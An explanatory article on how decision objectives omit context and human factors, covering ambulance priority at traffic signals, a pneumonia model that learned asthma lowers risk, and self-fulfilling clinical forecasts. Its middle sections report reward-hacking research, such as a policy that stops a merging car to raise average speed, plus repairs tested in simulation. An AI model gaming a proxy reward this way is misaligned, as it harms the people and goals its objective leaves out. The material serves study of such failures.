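# Representing context and human factors in automated decision objectives: traffic control and clinical care

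## How a correct calculation can lead to a harmful choice

An automated decision system is a computer program that uses data about a situation to choose an action or recommend one to a person. Such programs time traffic lights, help dispatchers decide which ambulance to send, and estimate which hospital patients are likely to die. Many of them give each available action a score and pick the action that scores best. Even when the arithmetic is correct, the choice can be harmful because the score leaves out something that matters to the people affected. For example, a traffic-light program may count an ambulance as just one of thirty vehicles, and a sedative dose may score well on survival when the score doesn't include the patient's pain.

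### The parts of a decision system

A system's *inputs* are the data it receives, such as vehicle counts from a detector in the road or a patient's age and blood pressure. Its *objective* is the quantity designers build it to maximize or minimize, such as total waiting time at a junction. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Engineers can write a policy by hand ("give the green light to the longer queue") or have the system learn one.

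In *reinforcement learning*, the system learns its policy from scores. It takes an action, receives a score, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total over time. The rule that assigns the scores is the *reward function*, which serves as the objective. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, applies these terms to hospital care. The situation is the patient's condition, as vital signs and laboratory tests record it. The action might be a dose of fluid or a ventilator setting. The reward might combine a short-term illness score with a long-term outcome such as survival. A factor that is absent from the reward can still affect what the system learns, but only if it happens to correlate with something the reward includes.

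Many medical systems only forecast an outcome, called the *prediction target*, and a doctor or a fixed cut-off turns the forecast into an action. Perera and colleagues separate the question "what will happen?" from "what should be done?" Much harm comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. For example, they may use the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. When an objective has several terms, a *weight* is a number that sets how much a term counts relative to the others.

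*Context* means the facts about a situation that affect which choice is right, such as that a waiting vehicle is an ambulance with a patient aboard, or that a patient survived because of intensive care. *Human factors* are what people experience and value, such as pain, lost time, or the wish to stay at home. (Engineers also use the term for a different subject, ergonomics, which is the study of how people handle equipment and displays.) An *omitted factor* is a contextual fact or human factor that is missing from the system's inputs or from its objective. Whether it is missing from the inputs or the objective makes a large difference.

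### One ambulance and thirty cars

In an invented example, an ambulance waits on a side street while 30 cars approach on the main road, which has the green light. If the controller switches the lights now, each car loses 15 seconds, for a total of 450 vehicle-seconds. If it keeps the main road green until the cars have passed, the ambulance loses 40 seconds. The controller's camera can tell an ambulance from a car, but its objective is to minimize total vehicle delay, which counts every vehicle the same. It correctly calculates that holding the ambulance causes less total delay, 40 vehicle-seconds instead of 450, so it holds the ambulance.

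The obvious repair is to count each second of ambulance delay as *w* seconds of car delay. Switching still adds 450 seconds of delay, and holding now adds 40*w*, so the controller switches once *w* exceeds 450/40, or 11.25. An engineer testing the junction in this traffic might choose 15 to leave some margin, and the ambulance would go first. But with 60 cars on the main road, switching adds 900 seconds, the break-even weight rises to 22.5, and the same controller holds the ambulance again, even though nothing about the patient has changed. For *n* cars the break-even weight is 15*n*/40, or 0.375*n*, so a weight of 15 works only for fewer than 40 cars.

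If a second of the ambulance's time really is worth fifteen seconds of a driver's, then 900 seconds of drivers' time is the greater loss and the ambulance should wait. But an engineer who chose 15 because it worked in the test probably meant something closer to "the ambulance goes first", and no fixed weight expresses that for every level of traffic. Raising the weight to 100 doesn't solve the problem. The controller then stops all thirty cars to spare the ambulance five seconds (500 against 450), and it still makes the ambulance wait if the queue is long enough and the ambulance's own delay is short.

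A *hard constraint*, by contrast, is a limit that the system may not cross, whatever it would gain. Suppose the designers forbid any option that makes an ambulance wait more than 10 seconds. The controller then rules out holding the main-road green before it adds anything up, and it switches the light whether the main road has 30 cars, 60 or 600. But below 10 seconds, the ambulance counts as one vehicle among many, so the controller treats a nine-second wait as almost as good as none. And if two ambulances arrive on crossing roads, there may be no option that satisfies the limit for both, so the designers need to decide beforehand what the controller should do in that case.

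A *priority rule* ranks the aims and uses a lower aim only to choose among options that are equal on the higher one. The controller first finds the options with the least ambulance delay. If two of them release the ambulance at the same moment but one keeps the main road red for longer, the controller picks the one with less car delay. This gives the ambulance the priority the engineer wanted, but it also means that saving the ambulance half a second outweighs any delay to any number of cars. Exact ties are rare, so the lower aim hardly ever affects the choice unless the designers treat small differences as ties.

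The right form depends on a judgement about people's time and safety that cannot be derived from traffic data. At real junctions, signal preemption often replaces the calculation by interrupting the normal timing to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light. Researchers have also deliberately given learning systems faulty objectives in simulations of merging traffic and insulin dosing to see how the systems behave.

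### Asthma and pneumonia

The fault in the traffic example is obvious from the objective, but a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s encountered one that was much harder to see. American hospitals had admitted more than 900,000 people with pneumonia in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely be treated at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable for those with mild illness.

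In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals in 23 states in 1987 and 1988. Each record included 46 findings, such as age, history of asthma, breathing rate, blood chemistry and chest X-ray results. The prediction target was death in hospital, which occurred in about 11% of the patients. The target did not include other factors, listed in a footnote, that a decision about home treatment would generally have to consider: illness short of death, time to recovery, whether family could help at home, and what the patient preferred.

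The team built eight models on 9,847 of the cases and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each finding, a program that learns if-then rules, and a neural network. The researchers compared the models by counting the deaths among the patients each one marked as survivors. When any of the models marked about 30% of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died. Across the range the researchers examined, the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point. Based on these figures, doctors might well have sent the low-risk patients home.

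*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which a rule-learning program, trained on one of the datasets, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia. The rule runs against medical sense, but it reflected a true pattern in the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

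Using the pattern to decide admission can cause harm. The model estimates the chance of death given the patient's findings and the care that hospitals used to give such patients, but the admitting doctor needs to know the chance of death if the patient goes home. These figures may be nearly equal for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, but they are far apart for an asthmatic patient. The asthmatic patient's estimate is low because of the care hospitals gave, so sending the patient home on the strength of that estimate removes the care that kept the risk low.

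The database held only inpatients. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote that any model built from it relies on the assumption that low-risk inpatients would die no more often if treated at home. They planned to check this on data that included outpatients. The assumption was false for asthma, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment*.

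A trained neural network has no readable if-then rules that a person could find and delete. Cooper and colleagues had already criticized networks because it is difficult to see what they have learned or to add medical knowledge that the data lack. On the 14,199 patients, however, the networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. AUC, the usual measure for comparing such models, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The team still ruled out the networks for a clinical trial and went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but held it in a single coefficient that anyone could change.

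Caruana and colleagues list several ways to fix the asthma error in a network, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or dropping asthma from the inputs, so that error alone would not have forced the decision. The concern was that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had spotted. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually vigorous care, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective and recommended against admitting them to hospital.

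Two decades later they returned to the same 14,199 patients with a model that was both accurate and readable. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *x*ⱼ is one finding, and each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how much that finding raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers ten pairs of findings that act together. Because the model only adds up its terms, a doctor can look at each one as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and is hard to read.

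The asthma graph was below zero, meaning that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as it had in the 1990s. An expert can redraw that term so that asthma raises the risk, or remove it. Removing it does not bias the rest of the model, because every term averages zero over the training patients. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is because these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and get more of it. They wanted further investigation before anyone edited those terms.

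Editing the graph can remove a dangerous value, but the records can't supply the right one because they contain no asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home. Whoever redraws the graph has to set its height from medical judgement. Experts can also only correct patterns that look wrong, so they would miss a misleading pattern that agrees with medical intuition. All of this evidence is also retrospective. The researchers foresaw the danger from records and kept the networks away from patients because of it.

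### When an accurate forecast steers treatment

Adding a missing treatment to a model's inputs is not enough, as Van Geloven and colleagues show with a model that researchers in New Zealand built from the records of over 400,000 people to predict heart disease and stroke. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for the tablets lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but she should not stop taking them. The prediction is probably higher with the tablets because doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and which the model does not include.

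Leaving out treatment causes a milder form of the pneumonia problem. British general practitioners use the QRISK3 calculator when deciding whether to offer statins, but it does not account for the statins that people in its development data started taking during the follow-up years. It may rate a person as low-risk partly because similar people later took the drug.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual checks for such errors after a hospital adopts a model can be misleading. In its example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to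 it.

In an invented example, a cancer centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with it and 20 without. The centre has always given everyone radiotherapy, so a model built on its records correctly forecasts survival rates of 60% and 40%. If the centre then treats only the patients with the 60% forecast, twenty more people die within six months than when everyone was treated. Yet anyone monitoring the model's AUC would conclude that the model was doing well, because the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, counting ties as half. It rises because the two groups' survival rates now differ more, so the forecasts better separate patients who survive from those who die.

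Conversely, if a model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients, their outcomes come closer to everyone else's and the AUC can fall, so a hospital might withdraw a policy that was saving lives. Calibration, the other common check, tests whether forecasts match observed frequencies. For example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival should survive. The model in the invented example would fail this check because only 20% survive, but it would also fail if the new policy had helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after it begins to guide decisions has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

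Their results come from mathematics and computer-generated data, for a setting with a single yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The pattern can occur, and in their numerical experiments it occurred without extreme treatment effects, but these results do not show how often it occurs in hospitals. To measure that, they propose trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare patient outcomes between the two groups.

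Continued use can also hide the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case in which patients are denied ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, if a model forecasts their chance of survival at below 10%. Stem-cell transplant recipients fall below that threshold and stop getting ECMO. Their survival may then worsen, and if the technology improves enough to help them, no one notices.

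As a remedy, most of this work points to forecasting the outcome separately under each option. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts choosing patients by their predicted risk with treating those whose expected treatment effect, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], exceeds a threshold. Here *Y*(1) is a patient's outcome with treatment, *Y*(0) is the outcome without it, *X* is the findings, and a higher *Y* is better. In the radiotherapy numbers, the effect is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones, so choosing by effect reverses the decision.

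Treatment effects are hard to estimate because no record shows the same patient both with and without treatment. Randomised trials address this, but they are often small and admit a narrow range of patients. Estimates from ordinary records require assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. As a compromise, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses an ordinary predictive model for the patient's history up to the first recorded visit and a causal model for changes after it. The forecasts are only as good as the causal estimates they use. The older mistake of reading a forecast as a treatment effect is still common, and *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, lists it among the recurring failures that researchers should report.

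### A missing term and a missing fact

The Pittsburgh researchers tried changing their objective. Wrongly classifying a patient as low-risk does more harm than wrongly classifying one as high-risk, so Ambrosino and colleagues gave the first error a weight, which they raised in steps from 1 to 80. When both errors counted equally, the rule learner classified 98.9% of the test patients as low-risk, and 422 of them had died. At a weight of 30, it classified 34.9% as low-risk, and 15 of them had died. This was the 1% death rate that the project's clinicians wanted, and they were content to let overall accuracy fall from 90% to 45% to reach it.

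The weight worked for the kind of harm it was meant to address, but it could not correct the error about asthma. An asthmatic patient who survived thanks to intensive care was recorded as a survivor, so calling that patient low-risk counted as correct at every weight from 1 to 80. Adding a term to the objective is enough to change what the signal controller at the invented junction does, because the ambulance is already among its inputs. The pneumonia model, however, has only 46 findings to work from, and none of them shows that doctors had sent the asthmatic patients to intensive care, or why.

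## Simulated merging traffic and insulin dosing

The Pittsburgh researchers could not send asthmatic patients home to see what would happen, but a simulator lets researchers test a faulty objective without hurting anyone. They can write down both the intended objective and a faulty version, train a system on the faulty one, and score its behaviour on both. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) did this with nine faulty reward functions, calling the intended objective the *true reward* and the faulty version the *proxy*. Other researchers have since used the paper's traffic and insulin simulations to test repairs. No driver or patient took part in any of this work, so it can show that a fault or a repair is possible but not how often either would matter on a road or a ward.

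### Nine faulty rewards

In the traffic simulator, a program controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among a larger number of simulated human drivers. It does not control traffic lights. The human drivers follow a standard driving model in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get close to the car ahead. The program receives the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them.

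The insulin simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. It models a person with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a glucose sensor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the program uses the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to choose the next dose. Pan and colleagues also used a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, in which the program tightens or loosens restrictions, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which it flies a plane over a river.

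They sort the faults into three types. A reward has the *wrong weight* when it contains the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a city may want short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions, but set the penalty for acceleration too low. A reward has the *wrong concept* when it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. It has the *wrong scope* when it covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways, because covering every road costs too much, may push congestion onto local streets.

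This scheme has no separate type for omitted factors. Pan and colleagues class a pandemic reward that omits political cost as a wrong concept, though it could equally be classed as a wrong weight, since omitting political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | Weight | No | No |
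| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too low | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too low | Weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Smooth movement underweighted | Weight | No | No |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
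| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine faulty rewards lowered the true reward as the researchers gave the program a larger neural network. These included three of the four wrong concepts but only one of the four wrong weights. The cases were hand-picked, so the proportions are weak evidence about faulty rewards in general. A reward marked "no" in the table can still lower the true reward under other conditions. In the Atari game, a reward that underweighted smooth movement did so when training went on for longer.

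### How larger networks stopped the merging car

The best-known of the nine cases is set where an on-ramp joins a busy highway. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed instead. Pan and colleagues trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. With a smaller network, the self-driving car merged and slowed the cars around it slightly, but with a larger one it stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging traffic. But the passengers in the stopped car were stuck, and the average commute became much longer.

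An invented example shows how stopping a merging car can raise the average speed while making the total commute longer. Suppose 20 cars each have 1,100 metres to travel, and one of them is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 55 seconds, for a total of 1,100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 22 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. The average speed is then 19 × 22/20, or 20.9 metres per second, so stopping scores better on that measure. But the 19 trips already total 950 seconds, so once the stopped car has waited more than 150 seconds, the total commute is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps growing while the car waits. However long the car is stopped, it lowers the average speed by only one-twentieth, but its commute time has no upper limit.

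Past a certain network size, the behaviour changed abruptly, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues found such shifts, which they call *phase transitions*, in four of the five harmful cases. An engineer who tested a few small networks and extended the trend would have had little warning. Letting the program choose accelerations more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

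They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions departed from those of a trusted policy that people had checked. When average speed replaced commute time at the merge, their three detectors had AUCs of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.71, so two of them did little better than guessing. Each detector did better on some other fault, but none was reliable on all faults.

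### Two opposite insulin experiments

The insulin results are easy to misread because later researchers swapped the proxy and the true reward. In the 2022 experiment, the proxy is health risk, measured by a medical index of how likely the patient is to suffer an acute episode of low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits and insulin. (An overview table in the paper gives the objective as minimizing health risk, but the text defines the true reward as cost.) Pan and colleagues take the position of a patient with little money, who may prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one.

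Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so it was worse by this true reward, although the patient was medically safer.

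In *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the proxy emphasizes saving money on insulin, and the true reward is the patient's health. A program that optimizes this proxy gives too little insulin and leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two later repair studies, from 2025 and 2026, also use cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. A fall in true reward therefore means an expensive treatment in the 2022 paper and a sick patient in the others. Real patients care about both cost and health, and the researchers chose which one to treat as the true reward.

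### Why strong optimization hurts what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect this kind of harm. Its model describes the world by *L* attributes that people care about, and more of each is always better. People's utility *U*(*s*) depends on all *L* attributes of the state *s*, but the system's objective depends on only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. Because resources are limited, a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* rises with every attribute, so lowering any attribute makes room to raise another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

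They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could still raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

In an invented example, a scheduling program divides an hour of a nurse's time between monitoring a patient's blood pressure, for *x* minutes, and relieving the patient's pain, for *y* minutes. The patient's benefit is √*x* + √*y*, but the program's objective counts only √*x*. If the nurse starts with 10 minutes of monitoring and 50 of pain relief, the benefit is 10.2. Shifting time to monitoring helps at first, and the benefit reaches 11.0 at an even split. But the program keeps shifting time until monitoring takes the whole hour and the benefit falls to 7.7. Someone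 who checked only the early results would have thought the objective was good.

The loss in this example is limited because pain relief can't fall below zero minutes. A second theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility *u*, however low, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem assumes that, for every *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

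The theorem depends on the objective never changing, the optimization continuing for as long as there is anything to gain, and the attributes competing. If relieving pain also steadied the patient's blood pressure, cutting pain relief would lower the program's score and the argument would fail. Something similar happened in the Atari game, where larger networks, rewarded for staying alive while shooting little, also earned more points because the plane scored by passing checkpoints. The merging case also fits the theorem only loosely, since average speed includes the stopped car but not its waiting time. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reported concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

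Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two solutions. First, if the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed. Second, people can revise the objective as they go. This guarantees an improvement if the system wastes no resources, the objective includes what people currently care about most, and the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. The repairs that researchers have tested on the traffic and insulin simulators are practical methods based on similar ideas.

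### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they are used to. In ordinary human driving, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Their definition therefore requires only that a proxy have a correlation *r* above zero with the true reward in the situations that a trusted *reference policy* produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the correlation depends on how the policy behaves as well as on the two rewards. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the rewards for the same merging fault, but they measured it on the driving of their own learned policies.

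The repair subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour from the proxy reward. The system chooses its policy π to maximize

*J*(π, proxy) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), with λ = σ √(1 − *r*²).

Here *J*(π, proxy) is the average proxy reward that π earns, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The *occupancy measure* μ_π is how often policy π reaches each situation and takes each action there, and μ_ref is the same for the reference policy. The χ² term is the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, averaged over everything π does, minus 1. It is zero when the two policies behave identically.

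Suppose the reference policy has a car standing still on the ramp 1% of the time. If we consider only whether the car is stationary, √χ² is about 0.1 for a policy that has it standing there 2% of the time and about 4.9 for one that has it standing there half the time. The penalty is therefore very small for minor adjustments and very large for stopping the car permanently. A proxy that correlates well with the true reward needs a smaller penalty, so λ shrinks as *r* approaches 1.

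Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least a positive multiple of the difference between the gain in proxy reward and the penalty. If that difference is above zero, the true reward must have risen, even though nobody has measured it. Copying the reference policy makes the difference zero, so a system that maximizes it can always do at least as well as the reference, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do better.

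The experiments gave the following median true rewards, in thousands, over five training runs. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Merging traffic | Insulin (truth = health) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
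| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone went very badly in both simulators. With the occupancy penalty, the system did better than the reference policy and closed about 85% of the gap between that policy and one trained on the true reward. Penalizing only unusual actions, as developers usually do when training chatbots, worked in traffic but not for insulin. A single dose slightly below normal is barely unusual, but a long run of such doses takes the patient's blood sugar to levels that the reference policy would rarely produce.

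These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who could do that would not need a proxy. The method also needs a decent reference policy to stay close to. If established practice neglects something, such as a patient's pain, a policy that stays close to it will probably neglect it too. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that the new policy does no worse than the reference policy.

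### Preparing for the worst true reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object to this tuning and propose a more cautious objective. Their system maximizes its worst-case score across all reward functions that have correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy.

The calculation is simpler than it sounds. After rescaling, any such reward is *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the proxy. The proxy is known, so the worst case is the one in which the remainder penalizes the new policy's departures from the reference as heavily as it can. This gives the objective

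maximize *r* *P* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *P*²),

where *P* is the new policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference policy scores zero, and χ² is the same measure of unfamiliar behaviour as before. If *r* is close to 1, the system mostly trusts the proxy. If *r* is small, it mostly avoids unfamiliar behaviour.

In both the traffic and the insulin simulators, this method had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is not very surprising, since the new method optimizes the worst case. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier system's network for estimating how unfamiliar a situation is had too little training, so the policy still entered situations that the reference policy never reaches. Training that network more thoroughly reduced the problem. In those situations the correlation gives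 no information and the worst case is unlimited, so Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.

The correlation *r* remains a guess. The researchers tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin because these gave the best worst-case scores. This method doesn't use the true reward, but it doesn't establish the real correlation either.

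Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, speed and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. Engineers can then see which weights would lead to the worst results. But this version's advantage shrank when Liu and colleagues scored it on features absent from its training. A list of features can be incomplete, just as an objective can. The researchers didn't try this version on insulin dosing, partly because choosing the right health features requires knowing what the clinicians want to achieve.

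### Correcting the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward itself. They keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction *g*:

repaired reward = proxy + *g*.

The system trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy. A person then chooses the better of two runs, one from each policy, and the system adjusts *g* to fit the choices and repeats the process. It models the probability that a person prefers run A to run B as 1/(1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B)), where *R* is a run's total repaired reward. This probability is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference between them grows.

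Many different corrections could explain the same answers. Suppose a person watches a run in which the car blocks the ramp and one in which it merges, and prefers the merge. The proxy ranks the blocked ramp higher, so something has to change, but the system could either raise the score for merging or lower the score for blocking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, because most known cases of reward hacking come from a reward that is too generous to bad behaviour. The system minimizes

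prediction error + λ₁ × (average of *g*² over both runs, where the proxy agreed with the person) + λ₂ × (average of *g*² over the preferred run, where it disagreed).

The λ₁ term discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The λ₂ term discourages changes to the run the person liked, so most of the correction falls on the run they rejected. Both weights shrink each round, so the answers can outweigh these assumptions if they are wrong. They are wrong for insulin, where the cost proxy penalizes good treatment too heavily because it is expensive. The method still did better there than the alternatives.

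Across the traffic, insulin and epidemic simulators and a small grid-world game, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy. They also matched or beat every other method in the comparison, including learning a reward from scratch and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The evidence is weaker for traffic, where the advantage over some alternatives was not statistically significant. For insulin, performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair. The longer training exposed remaining errors in the reward, as it had with the original faults.

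The reference policy matters less here than in the penalty methods, because it only has to provide a useful contrast. The repair did well even when the reference was an untrained network acting more or less at random. The repair does need someone who recognizes the harm. In all of these experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated that person by generating preferences from the true reward with some random error, because collecting enough answers from human experts would have cost too much. The simulated preferences therefore already reflected whatever the proxy had left out.

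A human judge might not be able to tell which of two simulated insulin runs is better for the patient. Each run has 5,760 five-minute steps, which add up to 20 days of glucose readings and doses. A diabetes specialist could probably spot dangerous lows, but couldn't tell from these records alone that the patient can't afford the insulin. Work on sepsis treatment instead draws its preferences from hospital discharge summaries, which at least describe real patients.

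## Ambulances at traffic signals

Cities used signal preemption to get ambulances past red lights long before anyone trained a controller to run traffic signals, and American cities were already measuring its effects in the 1970s. Preemption doesn't weigh the ambulance's delay against anyone else's, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right break-even weight. But a green light does little for an ambulance stuck behind a long queue, and basic preemption treats a cardiac arrest and a sprained ankle the same. Researchers have tried to do better by including emergency vehicles in the objective of a learning controller. Preemption has decades of field data, some of it poor, while all the results below for learning controllers come from simulation.

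### From detection to recovery

The US Federal Highway Administration describes two designs for detecting an ambulance so that preemption can begin. In the older one, the ambulance carries a transmitter, and a receiver at each junction picks up its light, sound or radio signal. In the newer one, the ambulance reports its satellite-derived position to a traffic control centre, which has drawn a virtual boundary, or *geofence*, around each junction. When an ambulance on a call crosses the boundary, the centre sends the junction a preemption request. It uses the vehicle's speed and distance to decide when preemption starts and how long it lasts.

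The lights can't switch the moment the request arrives, because other people may be in the junction. If the side street has a green light, the controller keeps it green long enough to meet the minimum times for vehicles and for pedestrians who are already crossing. It then shows yellow and a short all-red period before giving the ambulance a green light. If the ambulance's light is already green, the controller holds it until the ambulance enters the junction. Afterwards the controller returns to its normal timing and, if it is coordinated with neighbouring signals, has to resynchronise with them.

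The time needed to end the current signal phase safely determines how early an ambulance must be detected. In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian has just stepped onto a 15-metre crossing and walks at 1.2 metres per second, so they need 12.5 seconds to finish crossing. With 4 seconds of yellow and 1.5 seconds of all-red, the ambulance gets its green after 18 seconds. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it covers 270 metres in that time. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) gives the range of optical detectors as 150 to 300 metres. If detected at 150 metres, the ambulance would reach the junction 8 seconds before its green.

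Preemption therefore combines two forms of objective, a hard constraint and a strict priority. The controller must always give people enough time to clear the junction, even when an ambulance is approaching. Once it has done so, the ambulance comes first, however many cars are waiting.

*Signal priority*, used mostly for buses and trams, is milder than preemption. The controller might extend a green by a few seconds or start it a little early, but it keeps to its normal sequence. Louisell (2003), in *A Framework and Analytical Methods for Evaluation of Preferential Treatment*, contrasts preemption for emergency vehicles with *conditional* priority for transit, which a bus might get only when it is late. The two treatments can use the same equipment, but preemption is meant to prevent crashes and shorten emergency responses, while transit priority is meant to make journeys shorter and more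 regular.

### Evidence from real streets

San José, California, installed a centralised preemption system at nearly all of its city-owned signals between March 2018 and March 2019. In *CEVP Data Story*, Gehami (2019) compared 12,546 fire-vehicle trips from before the installation with 12,342 from after it. The analysis used a linear regression to estimate how travel time, in seconds, depended on distance, average speed limit, the number of other fire vehicles on the road, and the number of signals along the way. After installation, each equipped junction added almost no time to a trip, 5 to 7 seconds less than before.

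The estimate is plausible, but the study design doesn't rule out other explanations. The trips before preemption come from January and February 2018, those after it come from March and April 2019, and the regression has no term for traffic volume. If traffic was lighter in the second period, the estimated effect of preemption would include the time saved by lighter traffic. Gehami also found that signals outside the city's control, which lacked the system, added about 10 seconds more than equipped ones. Gehami says the lack of preemption probably explains only some of that gap, since those junctions may also differ in size and traffic.

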